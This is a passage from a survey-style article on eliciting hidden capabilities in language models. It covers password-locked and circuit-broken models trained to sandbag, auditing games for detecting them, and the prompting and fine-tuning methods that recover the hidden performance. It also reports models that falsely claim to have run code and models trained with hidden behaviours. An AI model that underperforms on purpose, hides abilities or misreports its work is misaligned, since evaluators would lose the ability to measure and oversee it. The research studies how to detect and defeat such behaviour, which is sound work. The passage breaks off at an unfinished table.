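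More surprisingly, it was about as strong when each subject had its own password. The researchers trained these models to give weak answers to a geometry problem that came with the algebra password, so each lock might have needed its own demonstrations. The evidence is a little weaker here because the separate locks worked less well. These models scored higher without the password and lower with it, which left less hidden performance to recover.

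The researchers suggest that training a model on biology brings back correct answers in other subjects because its general concept of a correct answer is more prominent than its concept of a correct answer in biology. Locks also spread across subjects. When the researchers left one subject out of the locking data, the model still underperformed on it, and demonstrations from that subject were no more efficient than usual at unlocking the model.

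Those models underperformed in every subject tested. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied the effect of a narrower lock. A red team trained five models, and a blue team tried to work out which ones were hiding abilities. Two of the models, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, were locked. One, Cedar, underperformed on a broad range of tasks, while the other, Oak, did so only on Intercode CTF, a set of computer-security puzzles.

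Fine-tuning on a single worked example of a task restored full performance on that task in both models. The models differed when the example came from another task. Training Cedar on one answer to a graduate-level science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 percentage points and its score at tic-tac-toe by 41. Training Oak on one example from a group of reasoning tasks raised its score on those tasks by 7 points but did not improve its score on the security puzzles. Training it on an example of a security puzzle raised that score by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. The team had fine-tuned Oak on reasoning and coding examples, seen no improvement on the puzzles, and classified Oak as harmless.

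Redwood Research's premise about a shared cause probably explains the difference. A model that does badly at both algebra and geometry has to stop underperforming to fit good algebra answers. Oak was not underperforming on the reasoning tasks, so fitting good answers there did not change its behaviour on the security puzzles. The comparison covers only one model of each kind.

In Cedar, the tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Training a model on that demonstration raised its tic-tac-toe results but did not significantly improve its performance on any other task.

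The password raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by only 13 points, so at least 22 of the 35 points gained by fine-tuning came from something other than removing the lock. Some of this may have been luck, because the method keeps whichever stage of training gives the largest gain on the test. But models with nothing deliberately hidden improved too. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one coding example raised the score on the reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as an example of those tasks did. This is weak evidence that ordinary elicitation gains can also transfer between tasks.

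### Why prompts are less reliable

In the 2024 experiments, prompting the locked models barely helped. Up to ten worked examples in the prompt did not unlock mathematics, and neither did two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) or paraphrases of the password. Only phrases very close to the password worked. But the researchers warned that they had not tried to make their models resistant to prompting and that the results depended on how well training had locked each model.

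An ordinary password lock changes what the model writes. Hofstätter and colleagues made the lock harder to remove by adding circuit-breaking, which also trains the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to be different when the password is absent. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the activations but leaves the prompt and weights the same. For steering, researchers typically record activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add the average difference to the activations while the model answers a new question.

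On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. This may be because a prompt has to influence the model only briefly to get a single-letter answer, whereas a program can fail if the model returns to its poor behaviour on any line. Combining methods helped, and when fine-tuning is impossible, one reasonable combination is to put worked examples in the prompt and prefill the answer by writing its first few words. Hofstätter and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

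Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on locked models of the same two kinds. The models came from a base version and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral. The table shows percentage accuracy after each method.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
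|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the circuit-broken base model, prefilling beat worked examples by 34 points. An evaluator who chose prefilling based on that result would have obtained only 25.4% from the instruction-tuned version, which had the same kind of lock. Yet training selected attention heads (described below) shows that at least 39.2% was recoverable from that version.

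Full fine-tuning did badly on the ordinary password-locked models, which seems to contradict the advice to prefer it. A likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison, and four answers to four-option questions contain at most 8 bits of information. In the 2024 experiments, MMLU needed hundreds of demonstrations. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model.

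The same researchers also tested unlocked models that they had prompted to give wrong answers. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score by 45.8 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by 8.7. The examples all came from MMLU, but they also raised Qwen3-32B's scores and lowered Mistral-24B's on two other benchmarks, WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The prompt's effect evidently depended more on the model than on the benchmark.

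The gains from fine-tuning on MMLU also carried over to the other benchmarks. Fine-tuning on four MMLU demonstrations raised Mistral-24B's score by 43.8 points on MMLU, 33.9 on WMDP and 69.6 on ARC-Challenge. The WMDP gain was therefore 77% of the MMLU gain, and the ARC-Challenge gain, where the model had more performance to recover, was 159%. This is a favourable case for transfer because the same instruction to underperform had lowered the model's scores on all three benchmarks.

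### Looking inside the model

Steering failed, but other methods that work on activations may still succeed. Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They recorded the heads' activity on 400 MMLU questions, once with a prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to underperform. Heads that normally varied together became less closely connected when the model was underperforming. The researchers then switched off a small share of the heads that had lost the most connections.

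Switching off the chosen heads raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24.3% to 53.0%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22.4%. The researchers had chosen the heads using only MMLU, but the score also rose from 24.8% to 45.5% on WMDP and from 16.5% to 60.5% on ARC-Challenge. Training a small set of parameters attached to those heads, instead of switching them off, raised the scores further (last row of the table).

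A weakness of the approach is that it needs an example of honest behaviour for comparison. For the locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues used the model's behaviour with a prefilled answer as this example, without using the password. An evaluator therefore needs a method that already partly works. If prefilling had no effect on a model, there would be little difference to find.

A cruder alternative is to add a small amount of random noise to the model's weights, which may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability. Taylor and colleagues found that noise roughly doubled the best scores of models that they had prompted to underperform. On tasks where a trained lock was holding the model back, the improvement was only about 9%, and noise also improved scores by about 4% where the models were performing well. Success on a model that is following an instruction may therefore be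 weak evidence that a method will work on a model with the same behaviour trained into its weights.

### A general fix that failed

The most useful method for an evaluator would need no demonstrations of the dangerous task, and anti-refusal training is a candidate. Evaluators fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests in general, and hope that other kinds of underperformance disappear along with the refusals. This training recovered hidden abilities in some earlier experiments, including those of Hofstätter and colleagues.

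Taylor and colleagues could not reproduce this success. Their models' refusal rates quickly fell to almost zero, but none of the models performed better, and performance got significantly worse on most tasks. Changing the training settings afterwards did not help. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the evaluation, which makes success more likely. If so, some of what looked like a general fix was training on similar tasks. The result also suggests that Redwood Research's proposal to prompt a helpful-only model may not work, because these models still underperformed after they had almost stopped refusing.

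### How planted locks differ from natural failures

These experiments show that a shallow block can be easy to remove, and that training on some subjects can also remove it in others. But they are probably close to the easiest case for elicitation. Researchers explicitly trained the first locked models to give strong answers just before the elicitation tests, which may have made those answers unusually easy to bring back. The weak answers also came from models trained to imitate stronger models, so they included some good attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. A model that underperforms for natural reasons might have neither advantage.

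One of the 2024 experiments suggests that the way an ability is hidden affects how much data is needed to unlock it. The researchers trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models learned the functions first and were locked by later fine-tuning, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total remained small.

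When a model fails a task without having been password-locked, it may have the separate skills it needs but rarely combine them, rather than having a complete ability that is hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* proposes more realistic experiments, in which the hidden behaviour is one the original model shows only occasionally, or one that emerges when a model combines simple behaviours it learned separately. These experiments would be a better guide to ordinary elicitation, where evaluators often have to make a model use its skills more consistently.

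The password lets researchers measure the score that the right prompt could produce, but not what the model could do with a search tool or a program that lets it retry failed steps, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about scaffolds. A password lock is also a fixed behaviour that does not adapt to the evaluator's methods. Research in 2026 has begun to examine whether models can resist elicitation by reinforcement learning.

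## Experiments with prompts

Prompting often failed on locked models, but it is usually the first method people try on an ordinary model because it needs neither access to the weights nor new software. It also makes transfer easy to test, since anyone can take a prompt that worked for one task or model and try it on another.

### Examples, reasoning and voting

In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question. A prompt for sorting online comments into toxic and harmless might contain two comments, each followed by the right label, and then a third without one. The model continues the pattern by labelling the third comment.

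When a prompt asks a model to classify toxic comments, examples show the model both what counts as toxic and what an answer should look like. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) separated these effects by testing a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on the Civil Comments dataset. With no examples, nearly all its answers were in a form the grader could not use, and accuracy rose with two examples and again with four. When the prompt instead told the model to respond only with True or False, nearly every answer was usable without examples. On this task, that instruction alone helped more than four examples had, and adding examples to it barely changed accuracy.

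Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the question is how much twelve pens cost at three for £2. A model told to work step by step can write that twelve pens make four groups of three, then that four groups cost £8, instead of producing the total immediately. Each step gives the model more computation and an intermediate result to build on. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022, using worked examples that included the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues reported in the same year that the sentence "Let's think step by step" gave similar gains without examples.

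Voting, also called self-consistency, means asking the same question several times with some randomness and taking the most common answer. Unlike pass@k, it needs no checker to pick out the correct attempt. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Voting helps only when the correct answer is already the model's most common answer.

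### A general recipe that worked outside medicine

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft combined all three techniques in a method called Medprompt and tested it with GPT-4 on nine sets of medical multiple-choice questions. First, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for a bank of questions with known answers, and the program discards any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. For each new question, the program adds the five most similar questions from the bank to the prompt, along with their reasoning. It then asks GPT-4 the new question five times, shuffling the answer options each time because models tend to favour certain positions, and takes the most common answer.

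On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 90.2%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4 with five examples and no written reasoning. When the researchers added the techniques one at a time, written reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and few-shot examples and voting contributed 2.2 each, though these shares depend on the order in which the techniques are added. GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used reasoning that clinicians had written for an earlier medical model. The researchers suggest that this may be because GPT-4's explanations suit its own strengths and weaknesses. If so, they might be less useful to a different model.

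Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine, so Nori and colleagues could test how well it generalised. They had set aside 20% of each medical dataset while designing the method. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those unseen questions and 90.6% on the rest, which showed no sign of overfitting. They then tested it on six other subjects, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, and on two sets of nursing questions. It improved accuracy by an average of 7.3% over simply asking the question, compared with 7.1% on the medical datasets, so essentially the whole gain carried over to the new subjects.

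Medprompt's results are good evidence that a prompting procedure can generalise across domains, with some limits. The procedure uses solved questions from each new subject, so the text of the prompt changes but the method doesn't. Every test was multiple choice. Medprompt also made five calls to the model per question while the plain baseline made one, so some of the gain on both sets of tests came from extra inference compute.

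### Models that already reason

An instruction to reason helps only if the model would otherwise answer too soon. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports little success in reproducing the earlier gains with several models. The largest average improvement on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. The instruction brought no significant gain even where it turned short answers into long ones, so the result cannot be explained solely by models already writing out their reasoning unasked.

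OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored higher on medical exams than GPT-4 with Medprompt, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make it reason before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Medprompt study, reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain question, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. On a Japanese medical licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, so that it could not have memorised the questions, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%.

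The researchers then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview separately. Five worked examples significantly lowered its score on MedQA, and across benchmarks examples generally made no difference or lowered scores. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and voting helped on every benchmark. The model reasoned for longer and tended to score higher when a prompt told it to take as much time as it needed than when a prompt said the user was in an emergency and needed a quick answer.

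METR's categories explain much of this. "Think step by step" corrects a model's habit of answering too early, which training had already corrected in o1-preview. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, which training had not removed. The categories don't explain why adding examples to the prompt made results worse, and Nori and colleagues suggest only that the examples may have confused the model.

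These gains and losses were small partly because there was little room for improvement. MedQA contains some mislabelled and ambiguous questions, and o1-preview may have been close to the highest score legitimately achievable. Extra accuracy was also expensive. Running the benchmark cost about $5 for 88% accuracy, $50 for 92% and $500 for 96%, the last using o1-preview with five votes. o1-preview is now two years old, so its worse performance with worked examples is weak evidence about current models. Later literature is harder to use because most of the articles on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited did not disclose whether reasoning was on.

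Telling very small models to reason step by step can lower their scores. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on cognitive tasks designed for children. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the instruction lowered scores by 23.5 points on vocabulary, 10.1 on understanding sentences and 7.6 on visual pattern puzzles. It also led to more answers that the grader couldn't read. The instruction therefore seems to help most in models that can reason usefully but don't do so by default.

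### Searching for a prompt automatically

People can also let a program write the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one such method, which improves a prompt by having a language model read about the prompt's failures. The method needs a set of tasks, a way to grade them, and a budget of runs. It divides the tasks into a feedback set, from which the model learns, and a selection set, for comparing prompts. Then it proceeds as follows:

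1. Run the starting prompt on every selection task and record the scores.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool to improve. At first the pool contains only the starting prompt.
3. Run that prompt on a few feedback tasks. Collect the transcripts, the scores and any text from the grader, such as error messages.
4. Show all this to a language model, which works out in words what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
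5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on every selection task. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks.

The choice of which prompt to improve, in step 2, has a large effect on the gain. Suppose prompt A solves selection tasks 1 and 2, prompt B solves only task 3, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A also solves task 1. It keeps A and B because each is the best on some task, and picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A search that always improved the prompt with the highest average score would pick A every time and never build on B, the only prompt that solves task 3. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, GEPA's method gave an average gain of 12.4 points,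 compared with 6.1 for always choosing the prompt with the highest average score.

HotpotQA, one of the benchmarks, consists of questions that require information from several documents. The system searches once with the original question, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version runs to many paragraphs, and almost all of it is knowledge about this one task. It includes instructions to look for documents the first search missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. It also gives an example in which the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should be about the region, for instance the Madeira archipelago.

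Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Over six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2% untuned, 48.9% with GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA's biggest leads were on the two tasks that involve searching documents, 19 points on HotpotQA and 14 on HoVer, a claim-checking task. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, by 38% to 32%, but the set has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

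The comparison favours GEPA in two ways. GEPA uses the grader's comments, while GRPO gets only a score. And as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. The results show that a good prompt can produce a gain with far fewer runs, but not that prompts can draw out more than reinforcement learning with a larger budget. The pattern across tasks also makes sense, because a paragraph can explain how a document search works but can't make a model much better at competition mathematics.

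### Wording, format and large swings

Changing a prompt can shift scores considerably even when the change adds no knowledge. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects earlier findings on this. In one, reformatting questions without changing their meaning moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. In another, researchers ranked prompts by how well each model did with them, and the models' rankings had an agreement score of 0.238 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of the literature on system-level instructions, found reports of clear gains in particular settings as well as reports of no measurable effect.

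Many of the largest effects of changing a prompt concern the form of the answer. *Augur* (2026) describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, in which a model has to choose one of five permitted actions. Only 11 cases had known answers. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B got eight of them right (73%) with the prompt used in the finished system, more than either of the other two models. With a generic prompt it got none right, fewer than either of the others, because it proposed actions that weren't on the list. Fine-tuning had evidently tied its behaviour to a single prompt, which is a risk for anyone who fine-tunes with one prompt and tests with another.

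Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a similar collapse in GPT-5 Mini, a newer reasoning model. They ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless additions to a prompt that would lower the model's score on competition mathematics. The search added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, around the instruction on how to present the final answer. Accuracy on problems from a later year than those used in the search fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the instruction's placeholder text instead of an answer. METR would call this failure spurious. A tester would immediately spot it by reading a few transcripts, but might conclude from the score alone that the model couldn't do mathematics.

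Longer instructions can also help one model and hurt another on the same task. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), one model given free-form instructions reported the same problem with a manuscript 358 times, ran for 37 minutes and scored 4 out of 40. With a checklist, it finished in under three minutes and scored 19. The same checklist lowered the scores of two other models, and the paper does not establish why.

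*LEVANTE-bench* reports an even sharper reversal within one family of models. An expert-style system prompt raised InternVL 8B's score on the pattern puzzles by 12.7 points but lowered InternVL 2B's by 20.3. The researchers also tried eight prompts on five models. On four of the six tasks, the prompt with the best worst-case score combined the shortest task description with a strict answer format. On a mental rotation task, no prompt reliably raised any of the six models tested above chance after the researchers corrected for the models' preference for certain answer positions.

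### Using a prompt on another model

In GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues directly tested whether prompts transfer between models by taking prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B and using them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. For comparison, they also tuned prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The table shows how many points GPT-4.1 Mini gained over its untuned score, and the gain from the Qwen3-8B prompts as a share of the gain from its own prompts.

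| Benchmark | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Prompt tuned on Qwen3-8B | Bespoke share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 31.0 | 27.7 | 89% |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 5.3 | 8.3 | 156% |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 15.9 | 11.5 | 72% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 4.9 | 2.0 | 41% |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33% |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 5.9 | 1.1 | 19% |
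| Average | 12.2 | 9.0 | 74% |

On average, the borrowed prompts did better than those that three competing search methods had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. But HotpotQA alone accounts for half of the transferred gain, and most of the possible gain on the two mathematics benchmarks was lost. The search settings also suited one model better than the other. Adding a step that merges two good prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about one point but lowered Qwen3-8B's by more than two.

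*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found much worse transfer over many more pairs. It tested system prompts optimised for each of 11 models on the other ten, using the third round of ANLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points from the receiving model's baseline, and most transfers were neutral or harmful. Results also differed depending on the direction of transfer between two models. The paper attributes these findings to each prompt having adapted to one model's pattern of failures, which the others did not share.

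The results probably disagree because some tasks needed more explanation in the prompt than others. In HotpotQA, the untuned prompt did little to explain the purpose of the second search, and any model would benefit from an explanation. Deciding whether a statement follows from a passage takes one sentence to explain, so an optimiser can do little except correct the quirks of the particular model it is tuning the prompt for. The mathematics results also fit this account, since the task needed little explanation and little of the improvement carried over. Nobody has tested this directly, which would require tuning prompts for many models on both kinds of task.

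Earlier studies also mostly suggest poor transfer. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that the formats that suit one model correlate only weakly with those that suit another. Voronov and colleagues (2024) found that the best templates did not transfer even between models in the same family. Both studies concern prompt layout, which contains no knowledge about the task.

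*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts for a mid-sized model, Flash. The resulting prompt also raised the score of Pro, a larger and stronger model, from 72.5% to 80% on Dyck, a bracket-matching task. The paper takes this as a sign that the instructions express general logic rather than the quirks of one model. However, Flash scored 91% with the same prompt, and Pro might also have passed 90% with a prompt written for it. The test covers only one task, and the paper calls for a broader analysis.

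### Using a prompt on another task

Researchers have studied prompt transfer between tasks less directly than transfer between models. Agrawal and colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each benchmark, and advice about a second document search seems unlikely to help with algebra. Medprompt did transfer between subjects, but it retrieved new examples each time.

The method in *ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) automates the fetching of worked examples, and stores their effect rather than their text. The researchers built ten prompts for each of 20 tasks, with 16 worked examples in each prompt. They ran a model on every prompt and recorded its activations, called task vectors, at the last position, where the model is about to answer. For each vector, they used a separate set of questions to find the layer at which adding it helped most.

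A small classifier compares each new question, given without examples, with the stored prompts. If it finds a close enough match, the program adds the matching vectors to the model's activations; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Over 20 tasks and four models, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.4% compared with a plain question, without lengthening the prompts. The method is a form of activation steering, which failed on the locked models of Hofstätter and colleagues, but nobody had trained the models in this experiment to resist elicitation.

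With a library that contained only mathematics vectors, the Mistral model's score on mathematics rose from 2.6% to 21.3%, while its scores in other subjects stayed level or rose slightly. The program is designed not to apply the vectors to questions that don't match, so the scores in other subjects mainly show that the classifier works, not that the vectors are harmless there. The low starting score in mathematics also suggests that part of the gain may have come from learning what an answer should look like, as it did with the comment-sorting examples.

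Wang and colleagues also report gains on unseen tasks, which is closer to real transfer. However, stronger vectors raised task scores but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which is a tradeoff in METR's sense. A task vector consists of one model's activations, so every new model needs its own library. Medprompt is similar in that its procedure can be reused but its contents have to be made again.

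General instructions have transferred better across tasks. Requiring a fixed answer format, allowing enough reasoning and voting over several attempts all help in many subjects, as long as the model has the fault being corrected. Task knowledge written into a prompt has transferred better across models, but it helps only on the task it describes. These two kinds of transfer can conflict. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, the learned prompts beat GEPA's by replacing abstract guidance with concrete procedures, but a procedure that closely fits one task is less useful on others.

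An evaluator who moves to a new benchmark can keep the general instructions after checking a few transcripts for format errors, but will probably have to supply new task knowledge. This may take little human work if there is an automatic grader. GEPA learned from 79 to 737 runs per benchmark and used most of its budget to compare candidate prompts. For the many dangerous abilities that have no automatic grader and only a handful of test tasks, someone still has to read the failures and write the prompt by hand.

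## Experiments with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and either a set of good answers or a program that can grade answers, but the engineer no longer has to find a prompt that works. It was the most reliable method on locked models. Gains on ordinary models are harder to interpret, because training can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones, and the gains may not extend beyond tasks like those in the training data.

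### What each method optimises

Supervised fine-tuning makes example answers more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a question x with an example answer y, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token, given the question and the answer so far. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the loss, and one to which it gives a sixteenth adds 4 bits. The formula treats every token alike. An example patch for the date bug therefore trains the model to reproduce its author's variable names along with the actual correction.

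In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the grader gives each of the model's own answers y a reward R(y), and training moves the weights in the direction

∇J = average over attempts of Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · R(y)

which makes an answer more probable in proportion to its reward. GRPO, the method that GEPA's developers used for comparison, replaces the raw reward with a comparison between attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries the date bug eight times and two patches pass the tests, earning a reward of 1 each. The average reward is 0.25, so training pushes the two passing patches up and the six failing ones down. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

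Engineers can use either method without training all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large matrix of weights W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers for that matrix. An adapter this small can learn only a limited amount from its training data. *Bits That Count* estimates this limit for a given number of trained parameters and uses it to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

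### Why a few examples can be enough

A single example can settle how a model should answer every question of a certain type. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A pretrained model can produce any of them, but the question doesn't indicate which kind the user wants. One example with the answer "4" removes most of this uncertainty, for subtraction as well as addition. If sixteen ways of responding were equally likely beforehand and the example fits only one, it removes 4 bits of uncertainty about how to answer every later question.

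Donoway and colleagues compare teaching a model a new skill to collecting a set of coupons at random. If a task involves n separate concepts and each training example covers one of them, the model needs on average n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples to see them all. For 50 concepts that is about 225 examples, and the model will keep failing on any concept it hasn't yet seen. This toy model explains why progress in teaching can speed up late in training, whereas elicitation tends to give most of its gain at the start.

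*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a case of the first kind. Fine-tuning on 29 examples of written reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on unseen examples of R1's reasoning improved, which an evaluator tracking only the loss would have mistaken for success. These smaller models evidently learned to imitate R1's reasoning without solving more problems.

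The paper interprets the difference between model sizes as a sign that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. That is reasonable for the 32-billion-parameter model, since 29 examples are too few to teach mathematics. But the difference doesn't show that the 7-billion-parameter model lacked the ability, and results from a different training method suggest that it may have had it.

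### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, limits the number of weights that training may change. The researchers choose some of a model's parameters at random, fine-tune only those, and measure how much of the possible gain this recovers:

gap recovered = (score after limited training − pretrained score) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − pretrained score)

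Training only 10 to 100 of a model's parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one (a score of 50%, for example, if full fine-tuning raises the score from 30% to 70%). Training between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. The share recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. This pattern held across task formats, domains, and model sizes and families, as well as for reasoning models and with more inference compute.

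A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold only 200 bytes. The researchers think of each trained parameter as part of an address that points the model to knowledge it already has. On this view, how quickly performance rises with the number of trained parameters could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

Some of the recovered gap may come only from answer format, as it did for Phi-3.5-mini with the comment-sorting prompts. Recovery is also measured against full fine-tuning on the same data, so "95% recovered" means 95% of the gain from that training, and the model may be capable of more.

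Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further by designing an adapter, TinyLoRA, that can shrink to a single trained number:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed, so training sets only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share the same numbers. The update can do little more than recombine directions the layer already uses.

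Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the information each method provides. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is only about whether the answer was right. A written solution carries many more bits, but most are irrelevant and the model has no way to distinguish them from the relevant ones.

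The size of the gain is uncertain. A table in the same paper, which takes its baselines from another study, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. Against that baseline, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gained about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. Differences in prompt or answer format can easily account for the 12-point difference, so most of the larger gain may come from format. Reinforcement learning outperforms supervised fine-tuning whichever baseline is used.

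The harder benchmarks give better evidence of a real effect. Over six sets of mathematics problems, the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% before further training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after training all of them. In another study, a model of this size gained little or nothing from supervised fine-tuning on 29 examples of R1's reasoning. The two studies may have used different tests, but together they suggest that a weak result from supervised fine-tuning can be due to the method rather than the model.

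Researchers have also begun to use limited training to detect hidden behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the adapter's parameters. They divided the resulting score by the score from updating the whole adapter. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, a behaviour that only a large search over prompts had found. With 5% of the adapter trained, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated code runs and 0.00 for two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out angrily and recommending hard drugs. Training the whole adapter hid this difference because the model learned all three behaviours.

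The fine-tuning examples needn't match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues took seven models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and fine-tuned them on related ones. For instance, they trained a model with a hidden scepticism about AI legislation on answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. These models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter was trained. This is a form of transfer, although the researchers had selected models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly. Any of the models could also have produced the behaviours if asked, so the method may work less well for abilities. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

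### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base versions to see whether reinforcement learning raises pass@1 more than pass@k for large k. According to the summary by Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gains in pass@1 can shrink or reverse with more attempts. This suggests that training made sampling more efficient without widening the range of problems the model could solve.

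A hypothetical example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 95% and lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.1%.

| Invented example | pass@1 | pass@100 |
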